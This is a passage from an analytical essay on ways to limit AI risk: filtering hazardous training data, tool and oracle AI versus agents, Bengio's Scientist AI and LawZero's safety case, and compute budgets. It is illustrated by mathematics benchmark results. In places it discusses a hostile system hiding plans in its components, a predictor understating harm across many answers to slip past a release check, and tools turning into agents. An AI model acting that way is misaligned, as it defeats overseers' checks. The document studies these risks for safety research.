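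A hostile system might hide a plan inside the parts that the learner needs. Drexler answers that the compressor can replace a needlessly complicated part with a fresh, compact one without anyone understanding the original. This works only if the compressor is trustworthy, so his assumption about timing is important. He admits that it can be extremely hard to judge what a system might infer from informal knowledge of the world. He also concedes that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum of reasoning from ends to means, so a specialist in circuit design may have some skill at strategic planning.

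It is also uncertain whether such a small learner exists. Drexler pointed out that the training programs of 2015 were already compact compared with the data they processed. But today's language models learn a new task from a few examples because they have trained on an enormous range of text. If quick learning depends on that breadth, compression can't remove much of the knowledge without slowing the learning.

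### Leaving hazardous biology out of training

A much simpler way to control a model's knowledge is to remove documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Their first filter searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the strict version, the researchers removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier also checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, so that only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. The filtering used less than 1% of the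 computation needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word-fragments.

To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions. A model could get 46% of these right just by picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version, they showed the model each option separately and took the one it gave the highest probability as its answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version. On multiple choice, they scored lower than an unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

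Filtering caused no apparent loss in abilities outside biology, including general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. It probably does reduce useful knowledge of biology closely related to the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their test of harmless biology because these subjects overlapped so much with the hazardous questions. A system for designing antiviral drugs would need much of the knowledge this filter removes.

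Removing knowledge after training, often called unlearning, has been less durable than filtering. Further training can undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps, apparently because they often suppress an ability without erasing it. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. Even ordinary training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one such safeguard, but it didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

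This resistance might not hold against an attacker with more resources, since the attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on hazardous knowledge.

In the most instructive test, an "open-book" one, the model received a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well, because they could still use biology they hadn't learned. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood further training combined with an open book. An attacker with a search engine can therefore get round the filter. The result is more encouraging for Drexler's purposes, since it shows that a model that lacks a body of knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could give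 trusted users a model connected to a restricted database.

The experiment doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection. It tested recall of facts in fairly small models, and the hazardous facts had a recognisable vocabulary, which persuasion and planning lack. To remove every document from which a model could learn to persuade or plan, a filter would have to discard most novels, newspapers and histories, and probably much of the biology too.

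### Mathematics, from special provers to general models

Mathematics is a fairer test of whether narrow systems are enough, because it meets nearly all the conditions that made chess suitable. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote its attempts in Lean, a proof-checking language, and AlphaGeometry 2 used a special language for geometry. AlphaProof also kept training while it worked on a problem. But even this project used a general language model to translate problems written in ordinary language into Lean, so that AlphaProof had more to practise on.

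A year later, an OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the company described it as a general-purpose reasoning model without special training for the Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without internet access or tools. An OpenAI researcher said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that wrote code for nearly ten hours in a programming contest. This fits Yudkowsky's view, since one training method improved proofs, programming and action on a computer, but it doesn't show that each resulting model had all three abilities.

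General models moved on to research in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that one had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. Ten more results followed in August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as attributing them to an early version of Astra, its next major model, and putting the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 in tokens.

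On 8 September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the smooth flow of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes a run in which about 10,000 copies of an AI agent worked together for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

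A broader release on 6 October contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, are fully solved. On that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. OpenAI says that the average result took computation equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

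### How the results have held up

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces the withdrawals to a wrong sign in one paper, which also affected two related ones. The company revised 14 others. Errors can spread this way because some of the papers depend on each other. For example, the proof about which equations have solutions in fractions uses two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it.

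About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Sutherland worries most about the results without one. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he expects most results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof does not show that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. This is easy to verify for one of the most important results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie, because its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition. An outside programmer has also rerun the Lean check.

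Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's group at Cambridge, which found that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page paper was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

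OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it. In November, the company published a claim that no algorithm can multiply large $n \times n$ matrices in fewer than roughly $n^{2.25}$ operations. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the Lean proof covers only part of this result. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that a mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, claims the true exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim.

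### Necessary, or only the cheapest route

OpenAI has published much less about how it made the October model than about what the model proved. The results span most areas of mathematics, and OpenAI calls it a frontier model, but neither fact shows how much of its training was mathematical. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* repeats the company's statement that a model had resolved over 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", but the statement doesn't describe what that training contained. Astra and Claude are better evidence of generality, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell these models for many kinds of work.

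One argument that generality is necessary comes from the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. The disproof applies class field towers, from number theory, to a question about points in a plane. An unsigned TensorFeed article argues that a system trained on only one of these subjects would have had no reason to connect them. This is plausible, but both subjects belong to mathematics, so the example supports training on all of mathematics and gives no reason to add marketing, politics or computer security.

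There is at least as strong a case that generality is merely cheaper, not necessary. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and serves a hundred fields, while a specialist for one field costs $50 million. A developer who wants to serve all hundred saves $4 billion by building the general model. A customer with a single problem will probably choose the general model too, since renting it for a few thousand dollars costs far less than training a specialist. General models can also read the existing literature directly, whereas AlphaProof needed problems translated into Lean. Companies may therefore stop building narrow systems long before anyone finds out how capable those systems could become.

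Some start-ups are still trying to build AI for a single domain. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) names several devoted to mathematics, including Harmonic and Axiom Math. A direct test of whether mathematics requires broad knowledge would train two models with the same amount of computation, one on everything and the other on mathematics plus only enough other text to make it fluent. If the second did as well at mathematical research, most of the general model's other knowledge would be unnecessary for mathematics. *Deep Ignorance* is only a small step towards such a test, because it removed less than a tenth of the documents and left almost every other subject in place.

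The result of such a test might not carry over to medicine. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist quoted in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, attributes the Yang–Mills result to a fixed target, a known strategy and an answer that a computer could check line by line. He contrasts this with quantum gravity, where physicists must still choose the right principles. The ministry's problem falls between these cases. The ministry can write down a test for a molecule, but a theory of what causes the disease may have to draw on patients' diets, their work and the habits of the doctors who recorded their symptoms. A system without knowledge of human life would miss those clues.

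## Systems that answer questions but do not act

Designers can limit a system's power to act without limiting its knowledge of human life, which it may need to explain a disease. The system then predicts, explains and recommends, and people decide what to do. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern, quotes an early version of this idea from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky pointed out that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action scores best. The tool then displays that action and its likely results, and the agent carries it out. He expected programmers to get the calculation without the action, since they can nearly always separate the two steps.

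In the ministry's case, a tool could mark the molecules most likely to work, and doctors would run the trials. But the tool would still search for the highest-scoring plan, and Wentworth worried that such plans can be dangerous whoever carries them out. More recent proposals therefore try to remove the search for a best action as well.

### Scientist AI

The most developed of these is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and a wide range of possible actions. Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals and can only answer questions. The paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning. An image classifier trained purely on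 examples has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its programmers counted one class twice as heavily as another.

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories of cause and effect and weighs them by how well they fit the data and how short they are. If $\ell(T)$ is the length of theory $T$ in bits and $D$ is the data, then

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid T)\,2^{-\ell(T)}.$$

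A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable, so it has to fit the data much better. The second part, an inference machine, answers a question $x$ by averaging over the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\,P(T \mid D).$$

Suppose two theories of the ministry's disease have equal weight, and a molecule has a 90% chance of damaging the liver under one and a 2% chance under the other. The inference machine outputs 46%. An ordinary neural network might have learned only the second theory and output 2%, because standard training doesn't reward it for keeping both.

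The design also separates what people write from what is true. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, whereas Scientist AI treats a drug company's press release as evidence that the company made a claim, then estimates how probable the claim is, given what might have led the company to make it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such probabilities are enough to design experiments, so science doesn't need agents that learn by pursuing rewards. For example, if both theories of the disease predict the same result in half of all mice, the experiment can't help to choose between them. But if one theory predicts a result with 90% probability and the other with 10%, the experiment removes just over half of the uncertainty on average. A system could make this comparison for thousands of possible experiments and give the chemists a ranked list.

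This is still a search, as Yudkowsky said of oracles, but for information about a question people have chosen. A more practical difficulty is that the average only covers theories the system has generated. Bengio and colleagues suggest supplying every theory that human scientists have proposed. This guards against neglecting a known explanation but does little for a disease nobody understands. They also acknowledge that the methods for generating theories have only worked in specialised domains, on theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models.

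### LawZero's safety case

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal argument for the design's safety. The argument concerns the Predictor, the part of the system that answers questions. Ordinary program code, called the Scaffold, controls when the system consults the Predictor and what it releases.

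The main requirement is that the effects of the Predictor's answers must not influence its training. Developers fix the data and the objective in advance, and training only brings the Predictor closer to the probabilities that follow from them. A system can learn to please people if they reward it for pleasing answers, but under this rule training cannot favour a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

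The Predictor also checks its own answers. If it gives harm a probability of $p_1$ when the Scaffold releases an answer and $p_0$ when the Scaffold withholds it, the Scaffold withholds the answer whenever

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% scores about 2.3.

A dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. For example, if a harmful scheme requires 20 such errors, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all 20 is $10^{-20}$. Bengio and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind, assuming that dangerous Predictors are rare among possible ones and that training does not push towards them.

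But errors can share a cause. If the data omit a whole class of side effects, the Predictor may understate all 20 risks at once. The theorem does not cover this case, because it measures harm by the probabilities that follow from the data, not by what happens. It also does not cover misuse. The paper specifies what the program that separates claims from facts must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for it.

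Honest predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose investors will fund a drug trial only if the forecast gives it at least an even chance of success. The trial has a 70% chance with funding and a 10% chance without it. A forecast of either 70% or 10% would then be correct, so a system free to choose between them would have some power over the result. The 2025 proposal avoids this by asking for predictions about an imagined world that the system doesn't affect. The 2026 version treats the system's output as set from outside, which gives a single answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues that the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts then reappears in the Scaffold. Moving the choice there is an improvement if people write down the Scaffold's rules in advance and others can inspect them, but someone still has to decide which forecast investors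 see.

LawZero has also published a non-technical overview, in which one component generates ideas and a neutral one estimates whether they are right. Another LawZero publication reports an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models answered easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since one kind of disturbance resembles a technique used in training, the researchers discuss whether a model could tell that it is being trained. The experiment is relevant to safety tests in general but provides little evidence about how well Scientist AI would work.

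According to LawZero (2025), a Gates Foundation grant supports the organisation's work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, with drug discovery among the intended uses. LawZero (2026) reports that the chip maker NVIDIA has donated computing resources for training and testing core components at scale. Nobody can measure how much capability this design gives up until there is a complete system to compare with an agent.

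### Turning a predictor into an agent

Like Bostrom's oracle, even a perfect Predictor could become an agent if a program repeatedly queried it for the next action and carried out the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block harmful requests, but they add that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's best plan may include turning the tool into an agent. The plan need not mention agents. The change could be a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. A commenter objected that a tool told to make a fixed number of paperclips and then stop would not propose an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that telling the tool to suggest a plan and stop ends its calculation but does not restrict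 what the plan contains.

The objection has some force for bounded tasks, since a plan that ends in a permanent agent does more than the task asks. It has less force against a plan that makes the system an agent for a month. If the ministry asks Scientist AI which plan is most likely to produce a drug by the deadline, the honest answer may well be to let a copy of it run the laboratory. The danger is that people will have good reasons to accept this plan, although they can decline it and nothing in Armstrong's argument shows that a predictor without goals would try to change their minds.

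### Why agents might learn more

Gwern gives two such reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first is speed. If people take up half the time in a process, a tool that does the rest instantly can only double its speed. People slow securities trading in this way, and traders who keep them in the loop lose to those who don't. The second is that people may stop being useful as checkers. In "advanced chess", where human players consult engines, the humans at first improved on the engines' choices, but by about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting the humans' mistakes.

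For the drug request, the loss may be much smaller. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 80 for laboratory tests, 15 for analysis and 5 for human decisions. A tool that makes the analysis instantaneous reduces the total to 85 days, and an agent that also replaces the human decisions reduces it to 80. If robots cut the laboratory work to 5 days, the project would take 10 days with the tool and 5 with the agent, so human decisions would take up half of the project's time with the tool.

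Gwern's second reason is that agency improves intelligence itself, because a learner does better when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose chemists know that a substance becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and want to find that dose to within 1 milligram. If each test shows whether one dose is toxic, always testing the midpoint of the remaining range takes 10 tests, while testing doses at random takes about 2,000. Choosing tests this way reduces the number needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

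Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of AI: in choosing which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and how to design the network. His main example is AlphaGo. Learning to predict the moves in human games made it about as good as a professional, and playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it explored positions that hadn't come up in human games. He adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, since an agent can always refrain from acting. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain.

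These examples support a weaker conclusion than Gwern draws. In the dose problem, a tool that names the next dose achieves the whole saving, because a chemist can carry out ten tests. Choosing which part of an input to examine happens inside the computer and gives the system no power over anything outside it. AlphaGo's extra practice took place on a simulated board. Gwern counts all of these as actions, but the proposal to build tools rules out only actions in the outside world, and Scientist AI also rules out learning from the effects of answers on that world. Tools are at the greatest disadvantage when learning requires more real-world choices than people have time to approve, as when a robot learns to grip objects.

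### What reinforcement learning and tools have added

Barak argues that nearly all of a language model's intelligence comes from prediction. Such models learn by making trillions of small adjustments on existing text, far more than a system could make if it had to act and wait for a reward before each one. In his example of a share-trading agent built on GPT-4, the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computation, and the training and instructions that make it an agent are a thin layer on top. He accepts that agents are useful and does not claim that tools would bring the same economic benefits.

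The reasoning models developed since 2024 offer a test because their makers first trained a predictor, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second stage raised the model's first-attempt score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. That stage took about 101,000 hours of processor time, less than 4% of the roughly 2.8 million hours used to build the predictor.

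So Barak was right about the computation, but a thin layer of reinforcement learning can make a very large difference to performance. The layer may also grow, since the AI company xAI said in July 2025 it had run reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 at the scale of the original training.

It is less clear that the second stage added new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models by how many problems they solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the original predictors caught up and then solved more as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that the predictors could already find most of the solutions and that reinforcement learning mainly taught them to find them in fewer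 attempts.

If that is right, prediction with many attempts can replace some reinforcement learning wherever an easy test can identify the correct answer. A theorem prover has such a test, but the ministry can't try hundreds of molecules on patients, so an answer that is right the first time is far more valuable to it.

The effect of tools varied. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) reported that running Python code raised o4-mini's score on the 2025 AIME from 92.7% to 99.5%, removing more than nine-tenths of its errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many subjects, code and web browsing raised o3's score only from 20.3% to 24.9%.

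Both comparisons support Gwern on one point, because rewards and control over their own computation made these systems better at answering questions, not merely more convenient. But the results date from 2025, and they don't show that a system must act in the world to reason well about it, since the mathematics training involved nothing outside a computer and the tests had known answers.

### The cost to a whole economy

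A few test scores can't show what society would lose by doing without agents. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates this with a model of economic growth. He compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI systems can replace workers and researchers and copy themselves. In the Tool World, output depends on capital $K$, technology $A$ and human labour $L_H$:

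$$Y = K^{\alpha}(A L_H)^{1-\alpha}.$$

In the Agent World, AI systems $L_{AI}$ join the labour force, each doing the work of $\omega$ people:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\big(A(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. For example, $\omega$ ranged from 1 to 10, and the productivity gain that tools gave each human researcher ranged from 10% to 90%.

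| Scenario | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the economy with agents is 3.55 times as large in 2045 as the economy with tools. A few runs with explosive growth raise this average considerably. Twenty years of growth at the median rates would give a ratio of only about 1.65.

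Much of the difference follows from the assumptions. In the Tool World, the number of human workers is a limit by design, and tools raise output only by speeding up research, so a tool that let every nurse and engineer work twice as fast would have no direct effect. In the Agent World, AI systems are safe, replace people perfectly and cause no disruption, and the model has no explicit limit on their electricity. The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing hardware can run. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number and used a range spanning a factor of 1,000. He presents the two worlds as extremes, not forecasts. The figures are best read as showing how much could depend on whether AI can multiply the supply of researchers.

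The physicist Anthony Aguirre expects a much smaller loss. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. The world already has millions of biologists, chemists and doctors, and better tools would let them achieve far more. He notes that AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models of GPT-4's size could alone drive 20 or 30 years of incredible growth. Webb's view is hard to reconcile with Sytsma's Tool World, where AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year.

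Aguirre admits that cures would come more slowly and calls this a real drawback. He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can build agents later, once they can guarantee safety, but may be unable to undo a disaster. Sytsma's figures give this argument some support. He calculates that the Tool World would match the Agent World if its safety and other benefits were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the output of 2025, depending on how strongly people dislike risk. His calculation covers only the years to 2045, and the benefits would have to be worth more if the two economies kept diverging.

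Waiting to use agents also works only if nearly everyone waits. In Sytsma's model, having agents that can copy themselves one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's output. A government that believed this figure would find it hard to restrict its own laboratories to tools while a rival's laboratories used agents.

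## Fixed budgets of computation, time and money

A government that won't give up agents can still limit how much computation, time and money each one uses. A resource budget is the easiest of the five limits to enforce, because the operator only has to measure use and stop the system when the budget runs out. Nobody needs to understand the system's goals or check its plans. Whether the ministry's month and million dollars are enough depends on how much searching the problem needs and how much of it a developer has already done in training.

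### Levin's universal search

With enough computation, a system can solve any problem whose answers a computer can check, provided that an answer exists, even if it knows nothing about the problem beforehand. Leonid Levin showed this in 1973 with a method now called Levin search. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the method runs every possible program in parallel but gives short programs more of the computer's time, with a program $l$ bits long getting a fraction $2^{-l}$. It checks every answer they produce and stops at the first correct one.

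If some program of $l$ bits finds the answer, and the computer confirms it, within $t$ steps, the whole search takes at most about

$$2^{l} \times t$$

steps, because that program gets one step in every $2^l$. With $l = 30$ and $t = 1{,}000$, this is about $10^{12}$ steps, or 18 minutes on a computer that does a billion steps per second. With $l = 60$, the same computer needs about 36,500 years.

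Levin search has no world model or instrumental subgoals, although one of the programs it runs might have both. So a hard problem doesn't strictly require a general optimiser. If it requires one in practice, this is because no one has enough computing power to run $2^{60}$ programs.

Prior knowledge shortens the search. If the searcher already knows which of 1,024 possible openings the right program has, it saves 10 bits, which divides the search time by 1,024, from 18 minutes to about one second. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports experiments in which a system that reused its solutions to earlier problems made universal search 1,000 times faster, a saving of almost exactly 10 bits.

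Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state this as a general rule. If $h$ is the solution and $D$ is the data a system has trained on, the greatest possible speed-up satisfies

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = I(h : D),$$

where $I(h:D)$ is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. Training that supplies 30 of the 60 bits therefore reduces the search from 36,500 years to 18 minutes. They also prove a ceiling. If a 20-bit rule generated all the training problems, no number of them can speed up the search by more than a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million.

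Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, gives a limit from the other direction. He considers searches that learn about a candidate only from its score, and proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge built into such a search removes at most one bit of searching. The cost depends on how many choices must all be right before the score improves. For one family of problems with 30 yes-or-no choices, his formula gives these averages:

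| Choices that must be right together | Candidates scored before success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 94 |
| 10 | about 1,500 |
| 15 | about 33,000 |
| 30 | about 540 million |

A budget of 100,000 candidates is more than enough for the first four rows and almost useless for the last. In a closely related family of problems, a method that reads the problem's data instead of guessing and checking the score finds all 30 choices with a few arithmetic operations for each. But Silva proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that every fast method fails on nearly all the problems in some family, even though those problems have short, fast solutions.

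Learning done beforehand can replace search during the task, so a small task budget may be enough for a hard problem if the model has already learned what it needs in training. A task budget is therefore a poor measure of a system's capability. A limit of $300 per task excludes what the developer spent on training, and a developer who finds the limit too tight can train the model for longer.

### Repeated attempts

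Language models search in a simpler way when a user asks the same question many times and keeps any answer that passes a test. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000, so the last 2,000 attempts add only 32 percentage points.

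Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Monkeys*, using models that are now old. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed per attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The chances evidently differed a great deal between faults, and many were very small. This variation is the main reason measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula for a single problem predicts.

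Repeated attempts with a cheaper model can also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

Repeated attempts are useless when $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero, and nearly useless when it is tiny. If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing at least one success. Brown and colleagues gave eight models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and none solved any. They suspect that the models had trained on too little code.

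The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model problems from a mathematics test without an automatic checker. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But someone has to pick out the correct answer, and a hundred times as much computation raised the success rate of common selection methods, such as taking the most frequent answer, from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

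For the ministry, a check means a laboratory test, which costs money and can be wrong. Suppose one proposed molecule in 1,000 works, and each test costs $2,000. The million dollars pays for 500 tests, which give a 39% chance of finding a working molecule, however cheap computation becomes. If better training raises the share of working molecules to one in 100, the same 500 tests give a 99% chance. If the test wrongly passes one useless molecule in 100, and only one in 1,000 works, about ten useless molecules pass for every one that works. More attempts produce more of both, so only a better test or better proposals would improve that ratio.

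### What larger budgets have achieved

Researchers have measured the trade-off between training and search most cleanly in board games. Andy Jones trained programs of different strengths to play Hex, and in 2021 he reported that a program with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much computation during play to play equally well. This held until almost no search was left.

The evidence for recent reasoning models is rougher, but it includes prices. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems whose solutions were known to take at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven problems for $36, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil, a program built around Astra that uses much more computation, solved nine for $1,888, which is about $926 more for each additional solution.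 Ten problems are too few to tell whether extra computation was starting to help less or there were too few unsolved problems left to show its benefit.

In the previous round, which had different problems, ProofCouncil solved seven for $3,200 and the OpenAI model it used solved five for $117. Both scores then rose by two while both costs fell. An open-weight system spent about $2,000 in the October round and solved nothing, which again suggests that a large budget can't make up for a weaker model.

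Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus combines language models with AlphaProof and a Lean checker. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) reports that it solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. The researchers then tried a simpler agent that alternates between writing a proof and checking it. This agent solved the same nine problems but cost more on the hardest ones. The better-organised search therefore saved money, but the comparison doesn't show that it let the system solve more problems, because it covered only those the full system had already solved.

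### FrontierMath Erdős

Most announcements of AI results in mathematics leave out the failures and the costs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, designed a test to record both. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test. Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, each worthy of a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

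Each model gets one attempt per conjecture. The attempt ends when the model succeeds, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours. The model works in a sealed software environment without network access, with programming and algebra tools and a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. It can also check how much time and money remain. A separate checker verifies that the proof is valid and settles the conjecture exactly as originally stated.

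A then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch's meter undercounted spending against Astra's $300 limit. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the meter used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's true prices.

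The mistake shows what a larger budget would have changed. Astra had about $550 per problem in this run and solved three problems. With a true limit of $300, it would have solved two, because problem 1 cost $405. That problem, probably Erdős's oldest open one, concerns how tightly one can pack whole numbers if no two different selections from them may have the same sum. He posed it in 1931 and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The estimate is slightly uncertain because the faulty meter also showed Astra how much money was left, and Astra paced its work accordingly. When Astra had actually spent $300, the meter still showed about $140 available.

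Epoch also made many less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Of the ten successful attempts at problems 74 and 126, two cost less than $100, six less than $200 and all ten less than $300, so a higher limit would have made no difference. Epoch also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, which was most of them, and every attempt failed. If all these attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 2%. At 1%, a solution would take a hundred attempts on average, or $30,000 at $300 each.

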